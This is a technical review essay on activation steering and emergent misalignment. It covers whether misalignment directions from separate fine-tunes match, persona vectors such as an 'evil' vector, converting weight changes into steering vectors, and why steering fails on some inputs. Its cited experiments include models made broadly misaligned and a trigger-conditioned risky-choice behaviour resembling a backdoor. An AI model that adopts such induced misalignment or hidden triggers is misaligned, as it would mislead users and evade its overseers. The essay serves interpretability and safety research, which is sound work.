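Testing one run's direction on another run's model avoids relying on cosine similarity. Li and colleagues did this with the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction from the activations lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code run's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

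The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing the second should have left the first nearly intact and had little effect. The increase suggests that something along the code direction helps keep the medical model well behaved. However, the comparison does not include removing a random direction, so it is unclear how much removing any direction would have disturbed the model.

Even similar directions are imperfect substitutes. If the donor run's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target run's, removing it from a shift along the target's direction reduces the shift's squared length by 64%, which leaves a shift 0.6 times as long as the original.

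In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) swapped components instead of directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on medical, financial and sports advice. For each run, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, by how far transplanting each head into the original model moved activations towards that run's misalignment direction. Three heads made the top five in all three runs. If each top five were chosen at random, all three would share 0.001 heads on average.

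They then replaced the outputs of these three heads in one fine-tune with those from another. The donor's heads restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the target's own heads on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the heads are interchangeable, but the test used only nine prompts, each with two fixed answers. Part of the similarity between the three directions also comes from how they were computed. Haseeb and Tahir used the same 50 pairs of answers for all three, and three closely related models given identical texts would produce similar differences anyway.

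Syed's experiment does not show that directions transfer between model families. Syed trained four small models from different families on insecure code and counted how many of 115 answers to non-coding questions contained code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51, and for three of the four models, random vectors of the same length reduced it far less. Syed then used regression to map directions from one model's activation space to another's. Six of the twelve mapped directions reduced the count by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular vectors of the same length reduced it about as much.

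In some of the same models, random vectors only as long as the model's own direction had little effect, so the mapped vectors were probably longer. A long enough vector in almost any direction may stop a model from inserting code. A successful transfer is therefore evidence for a shared direction only if a random vector of equal length fails.

### Directions found before training

If a behaviour has a fixed direction, researchers should be able to find that direction before fine-tuning brings the behaviour out. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2025 with persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits. They compared a model's activations under prompts that asked it to show a trait, such as being evil, with its activations under prompts that asked it to suppress the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that these vectors predicted and controlled the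 personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they still steered the finished chat model. The vectors kept changing direction during pre-training before they settled, so an early vector can steer a later model without matching that model's own vector.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to the model after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction, because a vector 45° off still has 71% of its length along the correct direction.

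Nadaf looked for a subspace instead of a single vector. Nadaf gave the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, 657 times the chance level, but were still about 45° apart. The same test on formal and casual style gave subspaces that overlapped by 0.80, so much of the agreement may come from using the same kind of contrast in every domain.

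Li and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activation space. Fine-tuned models tended to give less misaligned answers to prompts that were farther away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, misalignment had no consistent relation with distance. The correlation would be weaker for individual prompts, because they averaged groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Still, the result favours the local view across inputs. Fine-tuning seems to change behaviour most near its training examples, even if the change follows a direction that already existed.

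### Whether any one direction is necessary

Earlier work had identified a single direction that influences whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Nadaf tested the persona subspace for a similar role. The table shows the effect of removing it or adding it at different points:

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned answers | 27.5% with a random subspace, 27.7% with none removed |
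| Remove it only while the fine-tuned model answers | 36% fewer misaligned answers | 1.6% more with a random subspace |
| Remove it from weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned answers | 26.7% with unfiltered gradients |
| Add it to the original model at the highest usable strength | 45.4% misaligned answers | No misalignment from a random vector |

Adding the subspace was therefore enough to cause misalignment. The first row does not show that the subspace is necessary for the bad advice to generalise into misalignment, because the model also failed to learn the advice in its training data. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.90 to 0.00, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning the advice in the first place. The random subspace may also be a weak control, because it may normally carry much less of the activations despite having the right number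 of dimensions.

Removing the direction Nadaf found before fine-tuning left about two-thirds of the misalignment in the finished model. Either other directions can produce it too, or fine-tuning had turned the relevant direction away from the one Nadaf found. Intervening on directions and components identified in the fine-tuned models eliminated more of the misalignment, but not all of it. Li and colleagues eliminated 71% of misaligned answers by removing the medical model's own direction. Haseeb and Tahir restored the original outputs of five attention heads in each run, which eliminated 41% in the medical run and about 75% in the other two.

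Training can also counteract an intervention. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimiser compensated for the steering.

### Shared weight changes and the easier solution

Separate training runs can produce similar activations without making similar weight changes. Nadaf combined the weight updates of the three published fine-tunes into an eight-dimensional shared subspace, then blocked weight changes within that subspace during a new run. Misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. With about 700 answers in each condition, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of fixed answers, changed more than it did when a random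 subspace was blocked, but the result was borderline (p = 0.052). The new run evidently reached nearly the same behaviour through other weight changes.

Nadaf added together adapters trained on four domains, and the sum raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four did alone. If the four runs had moved the weights along one direction, and its effect were linear, the sum should have had about four times the average effect. The result does not seem to fit that prediction, perhaps because the adapters interfere with each other or because the sum goes beyond the linear range.

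Separate runs produce broad misalignment, even though a model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because models learn many characters during pre-training, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making the wrong answers in the training data more likely, but it also affects answers on other subjects. A narrow solution would have to depend on the subject of the question, and training does not favour that dependence when every example has the same subject.

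Several findings fit this account. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer and so much less information about how to misbehave. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution, but found none that clearly reduced broad misalignment while fitting the training data equally well.

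The effect is less dependable than this explanation implies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the data, including answer length, changed whether misalignment appeared to persist, and it found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. In Nadaf's runs, insecure code presented as teaching material caused at least as much misalignment as the same code without that framing, the reverse of the original finding. If fine-tuning strengthens whichever existing character best fits the examples, small changes to the data could select a different one. That would explain why runs on similar advice match each other more closely than they match runs on code.

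## From weight changes to activation shifts

Nadaf's experiment with blocked weight changes suggests that two training runs can change different weights yet produce much the same behaviour. A related question is whether a single weight change shifts the activations in the same way on every input. If it does, one steering vector can replace the weight change, and the behaviour has a fixed direction across inputs.

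Let h(x; θ) be the activation at one layer for input x. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko expand it to first order in a small weight change δθ:

h(x; θ + δθ) − h(x; θ) ≈ D_θh(x; θ) δθ

The right-hand side is the pushforward of δθ, and it depends on x because the Jacobian D_θh does. Averaging it over inputs gives a single vector that a researcher can add to the unmodified model's activations:

v = E_x[D_θh(x; θ) δθ]

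They propose v as a candidate steering vector with the same first-order effect on the loss as the weight change. That equivalence needs one more condition. Let Δ(x) be the pushforward on input x and s(x) the gradient of the loss with respect to this layer's activation, and suppose δθ affects the output only through this layer. The average change in the loss is then

E[sᵀΔ] = E[s]ᵀE[Δ] + Σ_i Cov(s_i, Δ_i)

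Adding v reproduces only the first term. The second term measures how well the shift is matched to each input. Suppose the output improves on half the inputs when one entry of the activation rises by 1, and on the other half when it falls by 1, and the weight change shifts the entry in the right direction by 1 each time. The output then improves on every input, but the average shift is zero, so adding v has no effect.

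### When the shift is constant

In a single linear layer, h = Wx and the pushforward is exactly ΔWx. Writing x as the average input μ plus a deviation x̃ splits the shift into a constant part and a varying part:

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔWx̃

The constant part accounts for this share of the average squared length of the shift:

‖ΔWμ‖² / (‖ΔWμ‖² + E‖ΔWx̃‖²)

A rank-1 update baᵀ shifts the output for input x by (a·x)b. If a·x is 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half, the mean shift is 10b, which accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the mean squared shift. If a·x is instead −1 on half and 3 on the other half, the mean shift accounts for only 20%, and half the inputs move in the opposite direction to it. A rank-1 update can therefore act almost exactly like a steering vector or hardly like one, depending on the inputs.

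Shifts at later layers vary more across inputs, because the non-linear layers in between respond differently to each one. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured this spread in their small transformer with the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions a set of vectors occupies. For weight changes drawn from the early recovery steps, the shifts on individual inputs occupied about 1.7 directions at the embedding layer, 9.6 after the third of the four blocks and 2.4 after the last. They do not report how much of each shift the average shift accounts for, so the constant part could still be large.

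### Which attention matrix changes

In an attention layer, each position in the text forms a query and compares it with a key from every position. The match between query and key determines how much of that position's value vector it reads. Ordinary transformers pass the matches through a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this step out, so the output at position i is

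o_i = W_O Σ_j (q_i·k_j) W_V x_j, where q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves for linear attention that rank-1 updates to the value or output matrix confine every shift to one direction, whatever the data. Rank-1 updates to the query or key matrix produce shifts whose direction depends on the context. Adding baᵀ to one matrix at a time shows why:

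| Matrix changed | Shift at position i | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Output, W_O | b Σ_j (q_i·k_j)(aᵀW_V x_j) | Always b |
| Value, W_V | W_O b Σ_j (q_i·k_j)(aᵀx_j) | Always W_O b |
| Query, W_Q | (aᵀx_i) Σ_j (b·k_j) W_O W_V x_j | A mixture of the context's value vectors |
| Key, W_K | (q_i·b) Σ_j (aᵀx_j) W_O W_V x_j | A mixture of the context's value vectors |

In the first two rows, the context affects only a number that multiplies a fixed vector. That number can vary in size and change sign, so the shift always lies along a fixed line but need not be constant. In the last two rows, the update changes which parts of the context the model attends to, and the value vectors vary with the context. Query and key updates can still resemble steering on a set of inputs with similar contexts.

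The result for value and output updates does not require linear attention, because the attention weights do not depend on these matrices. For value updates, it does require a single head. With several heads, a rank-1 update to the whole value matrix gives one direction per head, in proportions that vary with the input, so the total shift can change direction. A rank-1 output update still gives one direction with several heads. Both results apply only at the attention layer's output.

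In the paper's experiments, value and output updates produced exactly rank-1 shifts, as the algebra requires. Query and key updates spread over more directions and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices were trained, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effect did not just add to that of the value and output changes. So even in this simple setting, one cannot split a full fine-tune into a steering vector and a separate change in what attention reads.

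### LoRA adapters that act as steering vectors

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts scattered through its fine-tuning data to answer a new kind of question. They added rank-64 LoRA adapters to the feed-forward layers of Google's language model Gemma 3 12B, but not to attention. In one task, the model learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to name the city. In another, it learned the outputs of a function with a random name and had to describe the function. In a third, it learned to choose risky or safe options and had to report its own attitude to risk.

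An adapter on one well-chosen layer often generalised as well as adapters on every layer, and sometimes much better. On the function and city tasks, adapters on every layer almost completely failed to generalise.

They then examined the vectors that the best single-layer adapter added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1. A rank-64 adapter could have used 64 directions, so this alignment came from training rather than from a limit on the adapter's rank. But absolute cosine ignores both sign and length, so the comparison shows that the vectors lie roughly along one line, not that the adapter adds the same vector at every position.

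Adding an extracted vector tests that more directly. For one function, vectors taken from the adapters matched the adapters in early layers, although the vectors' results varied more and generalised less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. These vectors were still partly conditional, because the researchers added them only at the tokens of the code name for the function and city tasks, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk task. The researchers therefore supplied a condition that an adapter would have to learn.

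A fourth task shows that a constant shift can also produce conditional behaviour. The model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. With a vector added at the last token of every prompt, it was nearly 100% accurate on new prompts of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the attention queries at the last position so that later attention layers respond only when the trigger is present. In support of this, restoring the original queries at that position in all layers removed the effect of the trigger. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

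For the function task, Wang and colleagues also computed the obvious concept vector, the average activation on the function's real name minus the average activation on its code name. This vector worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. They were no closer to the concept vector of their own function than to those of other functions. Vectors trained with five different random seeds also had low cosine similarity to each other.

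These comparisons seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' explanation that training finds a representation of the concept that already exists in the model. If training simply found that vector, runs with different seeds should produce similar vectors. But dissimilar vectors can have the same effect, so the runs may still share a direction that cosine similarity does not detect.

### One gradient step compared with labelled examples

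Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested the pushforward on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using true and false statements. They took one gradient step, recorded the resulting activation shift at each layer, and compared it with a difference-in-means vector built separately from 80 labelled pairs. The cosine similarity between the two rose through the middle layers and peaked at 0.58 in layers 19 and 20. When they added the gradient-derived vector to the unmodified model, accuracy on held-out statements rose by up to 10 points, and the vector's effect at different strengths was close to that of the difference-in-means vector.

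A cosine of 0.58 is about 17 times the typical value for random vectors in this model's 896-dimensional residual stream. But the angle between the two vectors is still about 55°, and only a third of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do not claim that the vectors are identical, and they stress that the result comes from one model and one task. They describe the gradient method as needing no labels, but computing a gradient requires a loss, and a loss on true-or-false answers would also use labels.

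The match appeared only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which the paper calls intermediate and links to the scale at which random weight changes act linearly on the same model. At 10⁻³ the match collapsed, as expected if the step had left the linear range. First-order theory does not explain why the match also failed at a smaller step. Dividing a small step by ten should divide the shift by ten without changing its direction, so the cosine should stay the same. Rounding errors might swamp very small weight changes, but that explanation would be numerical rather than geometric.

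They also built steering vectors from random search. They kept the weight perturbations that most improved a task, averaged the activation shifts these caused, and added the average to the original model's activations. They ran 14 such tests on four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a control, each test also used a random vector of the same length at the same layer.

They write that the constructed vectors beat the random ones in 9 of the 14 tests, but in their printed table the constructed vector wins all 14. If the tests were independent and the constructed vectors no better than random ones, nine or more wins would happen about 21% of the time, and 14 wins only once in 16,384. Nine of the printed margins exceed two points, so they may have counted only clear wins, but they don't state such a rule.

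In the reported figures, the constructed vectors gained 3.1 points on average and the random vectors lost 0.4. Some of that advantage may not come from the weight changes. In the six tests where no single weight perturbation improved held-out accuracy, the vectors built from these perturbations still gained between 0.8 and 5.5 points. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko chose the layer and strength to suit the constructed vector and used the same settings for the random one, so tuning may have contributed. The vectors also affected other tasks. On OLMo-7B, a gain of 1.2 points on reading questions came with an average loss of 17 points on other tasks.

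### From finished adapters to steering vectors

A single gradient step is a very small weight change. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to whole LoRA adapters. They scale an adapter by a strength s and take the derivative of a layer's activation with respect to s at s = 0, which is the pushforward of the adapter's weight change. The steering vector is the average of this derivative over many prompts. This average is the constant vector that approximates the derivative with the smallest mean squared error.

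They bound two separate errors. The first comes from using a first-order approximation at a finite strength:

‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½‖s‖² Σ_i max ‖H_i‖

H_i is the Hessian of the activation's i-th entry with respect to the strengths (one for each adapter), and the maximum covers every point between zero and s. The second error comes from replacing a shift that varies with the input by its average. Its mean square is at most

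L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the data and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. In a single linear layer, the first error is zero because the activation is exactly linear in s, but the second can still be large. A weight change can thus be perfectly linear over distance and still have no good constant substitute across inputs.

Kunda and colleagues trained adapters to make three models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic, sophisticated language. They steered each model at one layer towards these behaviours, alone and in combination, and used a classifier to measure how often the requested behaviours appeared. They tested both the ordinary adapters and HeRD-Merging, a companion method that adds small corrections to the combined adapters and penalises estimates of both errors.

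| Model | Difference-in-means vector | Best of five existing methods | First-order, ordinary adapters | First-order, HeRD-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24.5% | 25.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 39.2% | 40.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.2% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 32.0% |

The advantage is large on one model and small on the other two. Adding the adapters to the weights produced the requested behaviours 78.2% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the vectors made from them. The drop was largest for analogies, from 74.2% to 20.2%, and smaller for bullet points, from 94.3% to 63.5%. This pattern is consistent with the idea that averaging removes what depends on the input, because an analogy has to fit the question, while bullet points look much the same on any subject. But the adapters acted in every layer and the vectors in only one, which could account for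 much of the gap.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports a far smaller gap when the interventions cover many layers and are trained on the task. Interventions at the output of each transformer block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% of the parameters. The block's output is a natural place to intervene because every matrix in the block has already affected it. The paper derives its equivalence between weight updates and activation changes to first order and warns that it may fail for large changes.

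### From steering vectors to weight edits

An activation shift v can be converted exactly into a weight change if the layer has a bias, since adding v to the bias adds v to every activation. Many language models have no bias terms in the relevant layers, so the change has to go into a weight matrix, where its effect depends on the input. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves that a LoRA-style update to later matrices can reproduce steering if the steering is locally linear. In outline, if steering adds Mx to an activation x, the next matrix W computes W(x + Mx) = (W + WM)x, so the update is WM. A constant vector does not have the form Mx, so turning one into a weight edit usually requires an approximation.

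Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, construct such an edit without any fine-tuning. They scale a difference-in-means vector to length 1, call it s̄, and add a rank-1 matrix to the layer that writes attention's output:

ΔW = α s̄aᵀ, where a = Σ_i sign(μ·v_i) σ_i v_i

Here μ is the average input to the layer. The v_i are the input directions in the singular value decomposition of W, and σ_i is how strongly W amplifies v_i. The signs ensure that a·μ is positive, so the shift for the average input is along s̄ when α is positive. For any other input x, the shift is α(a·x)s̄, which stays on the same line but varies in size and can reverse direction.

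The weight edits changed behaviour more than ordinary steering did in most tests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a judge model scored how evil answers were from 0 to 100. The original model scored 0, steering raised this to 14.1, and the weight edit raised it to 63.3 with no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A task vector from actual fine-tuning reached 95.6. When the model was prompted to be evil, subtracting the edit cut the score from 95.4 to 0.5, while subtracting the steering vector cut it only to 58.7.

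Perin and colleagues repeated the comparison with both methods at layer 16 and a range of strengths, and the edit still gave a better balance between the trait and MMLU accuracy. They conclude that the advantage comes from encoding the intervention in the weights. But storing the intervention there can't by itself explain the advantage, because adding a constant to a bias is the same computation as adding it while the model runs. The edit differs from steering in the factor a·x, which varies with the input. The edit may therefore have a larger effect on inputs that resemble the examples of the trait and a smaller effect on MMLU questions, which would protect accuracy. Fixing a·x at its average value would test this. If the advantage then disappeared, it would have come from the edit's dependence on the input.

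Their edits also combine by addition, exactly if all the traits share the same μ and approximately otherwise. The results on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because subtracting the hallucination edit alone cut the evil score from 69.9 to 0.02, leaving a combined edit almost no room to improve on it. This large side effect also suggests that the edits are not specific to the traits they are named after.

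### Constant vectors after reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that a constant shift can replace a weight change comes from image generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Other groups had already tuned these models by reinforcement learning to render text legibly, arrange objects correctly or please human judges. Meral and colleagues took each untuned model, froze its weights and added a vector to the output of every block. The vectors differed between early and late steps and between image and text positions, but were the same for every prompt and random starting point.

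They obtained the vectors in two ways. One was to average the difference in activations between the tuned and untuned models. The other was to fit the vectors so that the untuned model's output matched that of the tuned model. The table shows the share of the tuned model's improvement that each method recovered, for four of the six image models:

| Model and what the tuning improved | Average shift | Fitted vectors |
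|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, arrangement of objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference (all weights tuned) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The fitted vectors recovered at least 90% on all six. On two video models, they recovered 89.8% and 111.9%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning slightly outperformed the LoRA-tuned models on both rewards tested.

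The contrast between the two columns matters for every method that averages shifts. For legible text, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average shift kept 96% of their benefit. The average is the constant vector closest to the activation shifts, but it doesn't account for how strongly later layers respond to each part of a shift. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used averages, as did Kunda and colleagues, so their results may understate what the best constant vector could do.

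A constant vector can help to render different words in different pictures because attention makes its effect depend on the prompt. If every text key moves by the same vector k, the odds that an image position with query q reads from the text and not from the image are multiplied by

exp(q·k/√d)

where d is the width of the attention head. Since q varies, the same shift makes some positions read more from the text and others less. When Meral and colleagues gave image positions the original text keys and values, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their benefit for legible text. The model tuned for legible text kept 26.4% of its own, so the two seem to work largely by the same route.

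Constant vectors did less well after supervised fine-tuning that taught a generator to draw a person or object it did not know. They recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. After reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage over the constant vectors. This supports Meral and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards things it can already do, whereas new information may require a shift that depends on the input.

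Not every adapter that changes a model's general manner reduces to a vector, either. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, a researcher trained 20 LoRAs to push a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model away from its usual answers. The researcher then extracted the average activation shift from each LoRA and had another model compare the vector's effect on behaviour with the LoRA's. Five matched closely. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector did not. The other 15 might still have a good constant substitute that averaging missed, given how badly averages did for legible text.

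Whether a constant vector can replace a weight change therefore depends only partly on where the change acts. A bias change adds the same vector for every input at its own layer. A rank-1 output change shifts activations along one line, and the shift is constant only if its size is about equal across inputs. The effects of query and key changes generally depend on the context. The behaviour matters as much as the weights. A constant vector is most likely to work when the weight change only has to increase the model's use of an ability it already has, though the vector can still fail on some prompts when average recovery is high.

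## One steering vector tested on many inputs

Failures on particular prompts are easy to overlook with a difference-in-means vector, because an average can have a clear direction even when the examples behind it don't share one. Take four pairs of examples with these activation differences:

(4, 1), (4, −1), (−2, 3), (−2, −3)

The four differences average to (1, 0). The first two have a cosine of 0.97 with that average, but the other two point away from it, with a cosine of −0.55. A second set, made of two copies each of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), has the same average, but every member has a cosine of 0.995 with it. Someone who keeps only the average, which is the steering vector, cannot tell which set it came from.

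Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. It is 0.21 for the first set and 0.995 for the second. Agreement would be above zero even for unrelated differences, because the steering vector is their average. For 250 unrelated differences of equal length, it would be about 1/√250, or 0.06.

The average difference can be estimated reliably even when the individual differences agree poorly. If differences of equal length have an average cosine of only 0.1 with each other, the averages of two separate sets of 250 will still have a cosine of about 0.97. Estimating a direction twice is therefore a good check on noise, but it doesn't reveal disagreement among the examples.

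Agreement is also only indirect evidence about a vector's effects. To first order, adding a small vector v changes the behaviour score on input i by s_iᵀv, where s_i is the gradient of the score on that input. A difference-in-means vector is computed without these gradients, so it is not guaranteed to raise the score on every input.

### How often steering backfires

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of steering effects on individual inputs. It tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. For each question, the researchers added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They called the slope of this difference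 against strength "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. In some datasets, the slopes formed two clusters, one on each side of zero, so the average slope was not typical of either cluster.

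The answer format caused part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B, and Yes or No, stood for the behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured either label. It still worked better when the intended answer had a particular label, and the favoured label differed between datasets. This label bias explained much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others. Mostly the same datasets were steerable in both models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour or the questions than on the particular model. When the researchers changed the instructions in the prompt, vectors that had worked usually still did, but less well on average.

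In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict these failures. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at a strength of 1. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, and 50% is what a vector with no systematic effect would give.

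They also built each vector in seven ways, with or without instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet all seven methods had a positive effect on average and none was clearly best. When one method steered well on a dataset, the others tended to as well.

### What predicts reliability

Across the 36 datasets, higher directional agreement went with a larger average effect and a smaller share of questions that moved the wrong way. Separation between the positive and negative examples predicted both outcomes too. To measure it, Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and computed

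d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the projected positive and negative activations, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 2% of normally distributed examples. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and the threshold misclassifies 31%.

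Directional agreement and separation measure different things. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that re-pairing the positive and negative examples can change directional agreement without changing the steering vector. Re-pairing also leaves separation (d′) unchanged. But the two predictors were correlated across datasets, so these experiments provide little evidence about which one matters more.

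Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. The answer format could also explain low agreement. They recorded activations at the answer label, so each difference includes whatever distinguishes A from B. Suppose the behaviour always contributes (1, 0), while the label contributes (0, 3) when A is the intended answer and (0, −3) when B is. If A and B are intended equally often, the label parts cancel and the average difference points in the behaviour's direction, but each individual difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with that average. Agreement would then be low even though the behaviour has a single fixed direction.

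One could measure how much of the disagreement comes from labels by computing agreement separately for questions where the intended answer is A and questions where it is B. Even then, agreement would predict reliability only for a whole dataset, which isn't enough to decide whether to steer a particular prompt.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that failures on single inputs are partly unpredictable, and that better vectors would not remove them. Their hypothesis keeps the fixed view's assumption that each concept has a fixed direction in activation space, but drops the assumption that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, their directions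 cannot all be perpendicular.

For one input, let r be the model's current representation and r_c a representation that would produce a fluent answer expressing concept c. The difference between them is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

where the aᵢ are the concept directions and the αᵢ their strengths. This difference is the axis of the cylinder. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel, because the total lies along the axis.

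Suppose the target concept contributes (1, 1) and another concept contributes (1, −1), so the axis is (2, 0). The steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.89 with the axis. But the first is 0.75 times the target's contribution plus 0.25 times the other's, and the second has these weights reversed. If the hypothesis is correct, the first vector brings out the target concept readily, and the second delays or suppresses it.

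With many concepts, the perpendicular parts fill a space of many dimensions. Gao and colleagues summarise this space with a plane spanned by the target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction of the others. The angle of a steering vector's deviation within this plane determines whether the vector falls in a sensitive sector, where steering works easily, or an insensitive one. The axis and the plane both vary between inputs, so the same steering vector can fall in different sectors on different inputs.

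The size of the deviation is easy to calculate from the steering vector and the axis, so the hypothesis allows a visible trend over many inputs. The sector, however, depends on the mixture of concepts, and different mixtures can give the same axis. In the example, (2, 0) could also be twice a third concept with direction (1, 0). Gao and colleagues prove that the axis and the steering vector are therefore not enough to determine the sector reliably. Their theorem does not rule out predicting the sector from other information, such as the gradient s_i on the given input.

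### Tests of the cylinder

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, at two layers of each. To map the region around single inputs, they trained steering vectors with 20 different maximum lengths to make a chosen answer more likely. They took the axis and plane from the main directions among those vectors, then measured the loss at many points around the axis. Some angles in the plane consistently gave a lower loss than others.

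Any smooth loss would show this pattern near one point. If g is the part of its gradient that lies in the plane, a small deviation of length ρ at angle φ from g changes the loss by about ρ‖g‖cos φ. One side of the plane is then better and the opposite side worse, whether or not overlapping concepts are responsible. The good and bad sectors also stayed in roughly the same place as the researchers moved along the axis, which is more informative because it means that the gradient within the plane hardly turned.

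They also derived three predictions that don't require knowing the true concept directions.

*The perpendicular part strengthens the effect but destabilises the text.* They shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector in steps while leaving the part along the axis unchanged. With more of the perpendicular part, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down sooner. However, shrinking one part shortens the whole vector. If a steering vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the axis, removing its perpendicular part takes away 40% of its length, and a longer vector might have both effects anyway. A control with vectors of equal length would separate the effect of the perpendicular part from the effect of length.

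Steerability, after a correction for length, is predicted to follow a product of powers of sin θ and cos θ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis. When the sum of the two exponents was varied, the best obtainable correlation had a single peak, as predicted. But the formula gives zero steerability when θ is zero, while the hypothesis describes a vector exactly along the axis as ideal.

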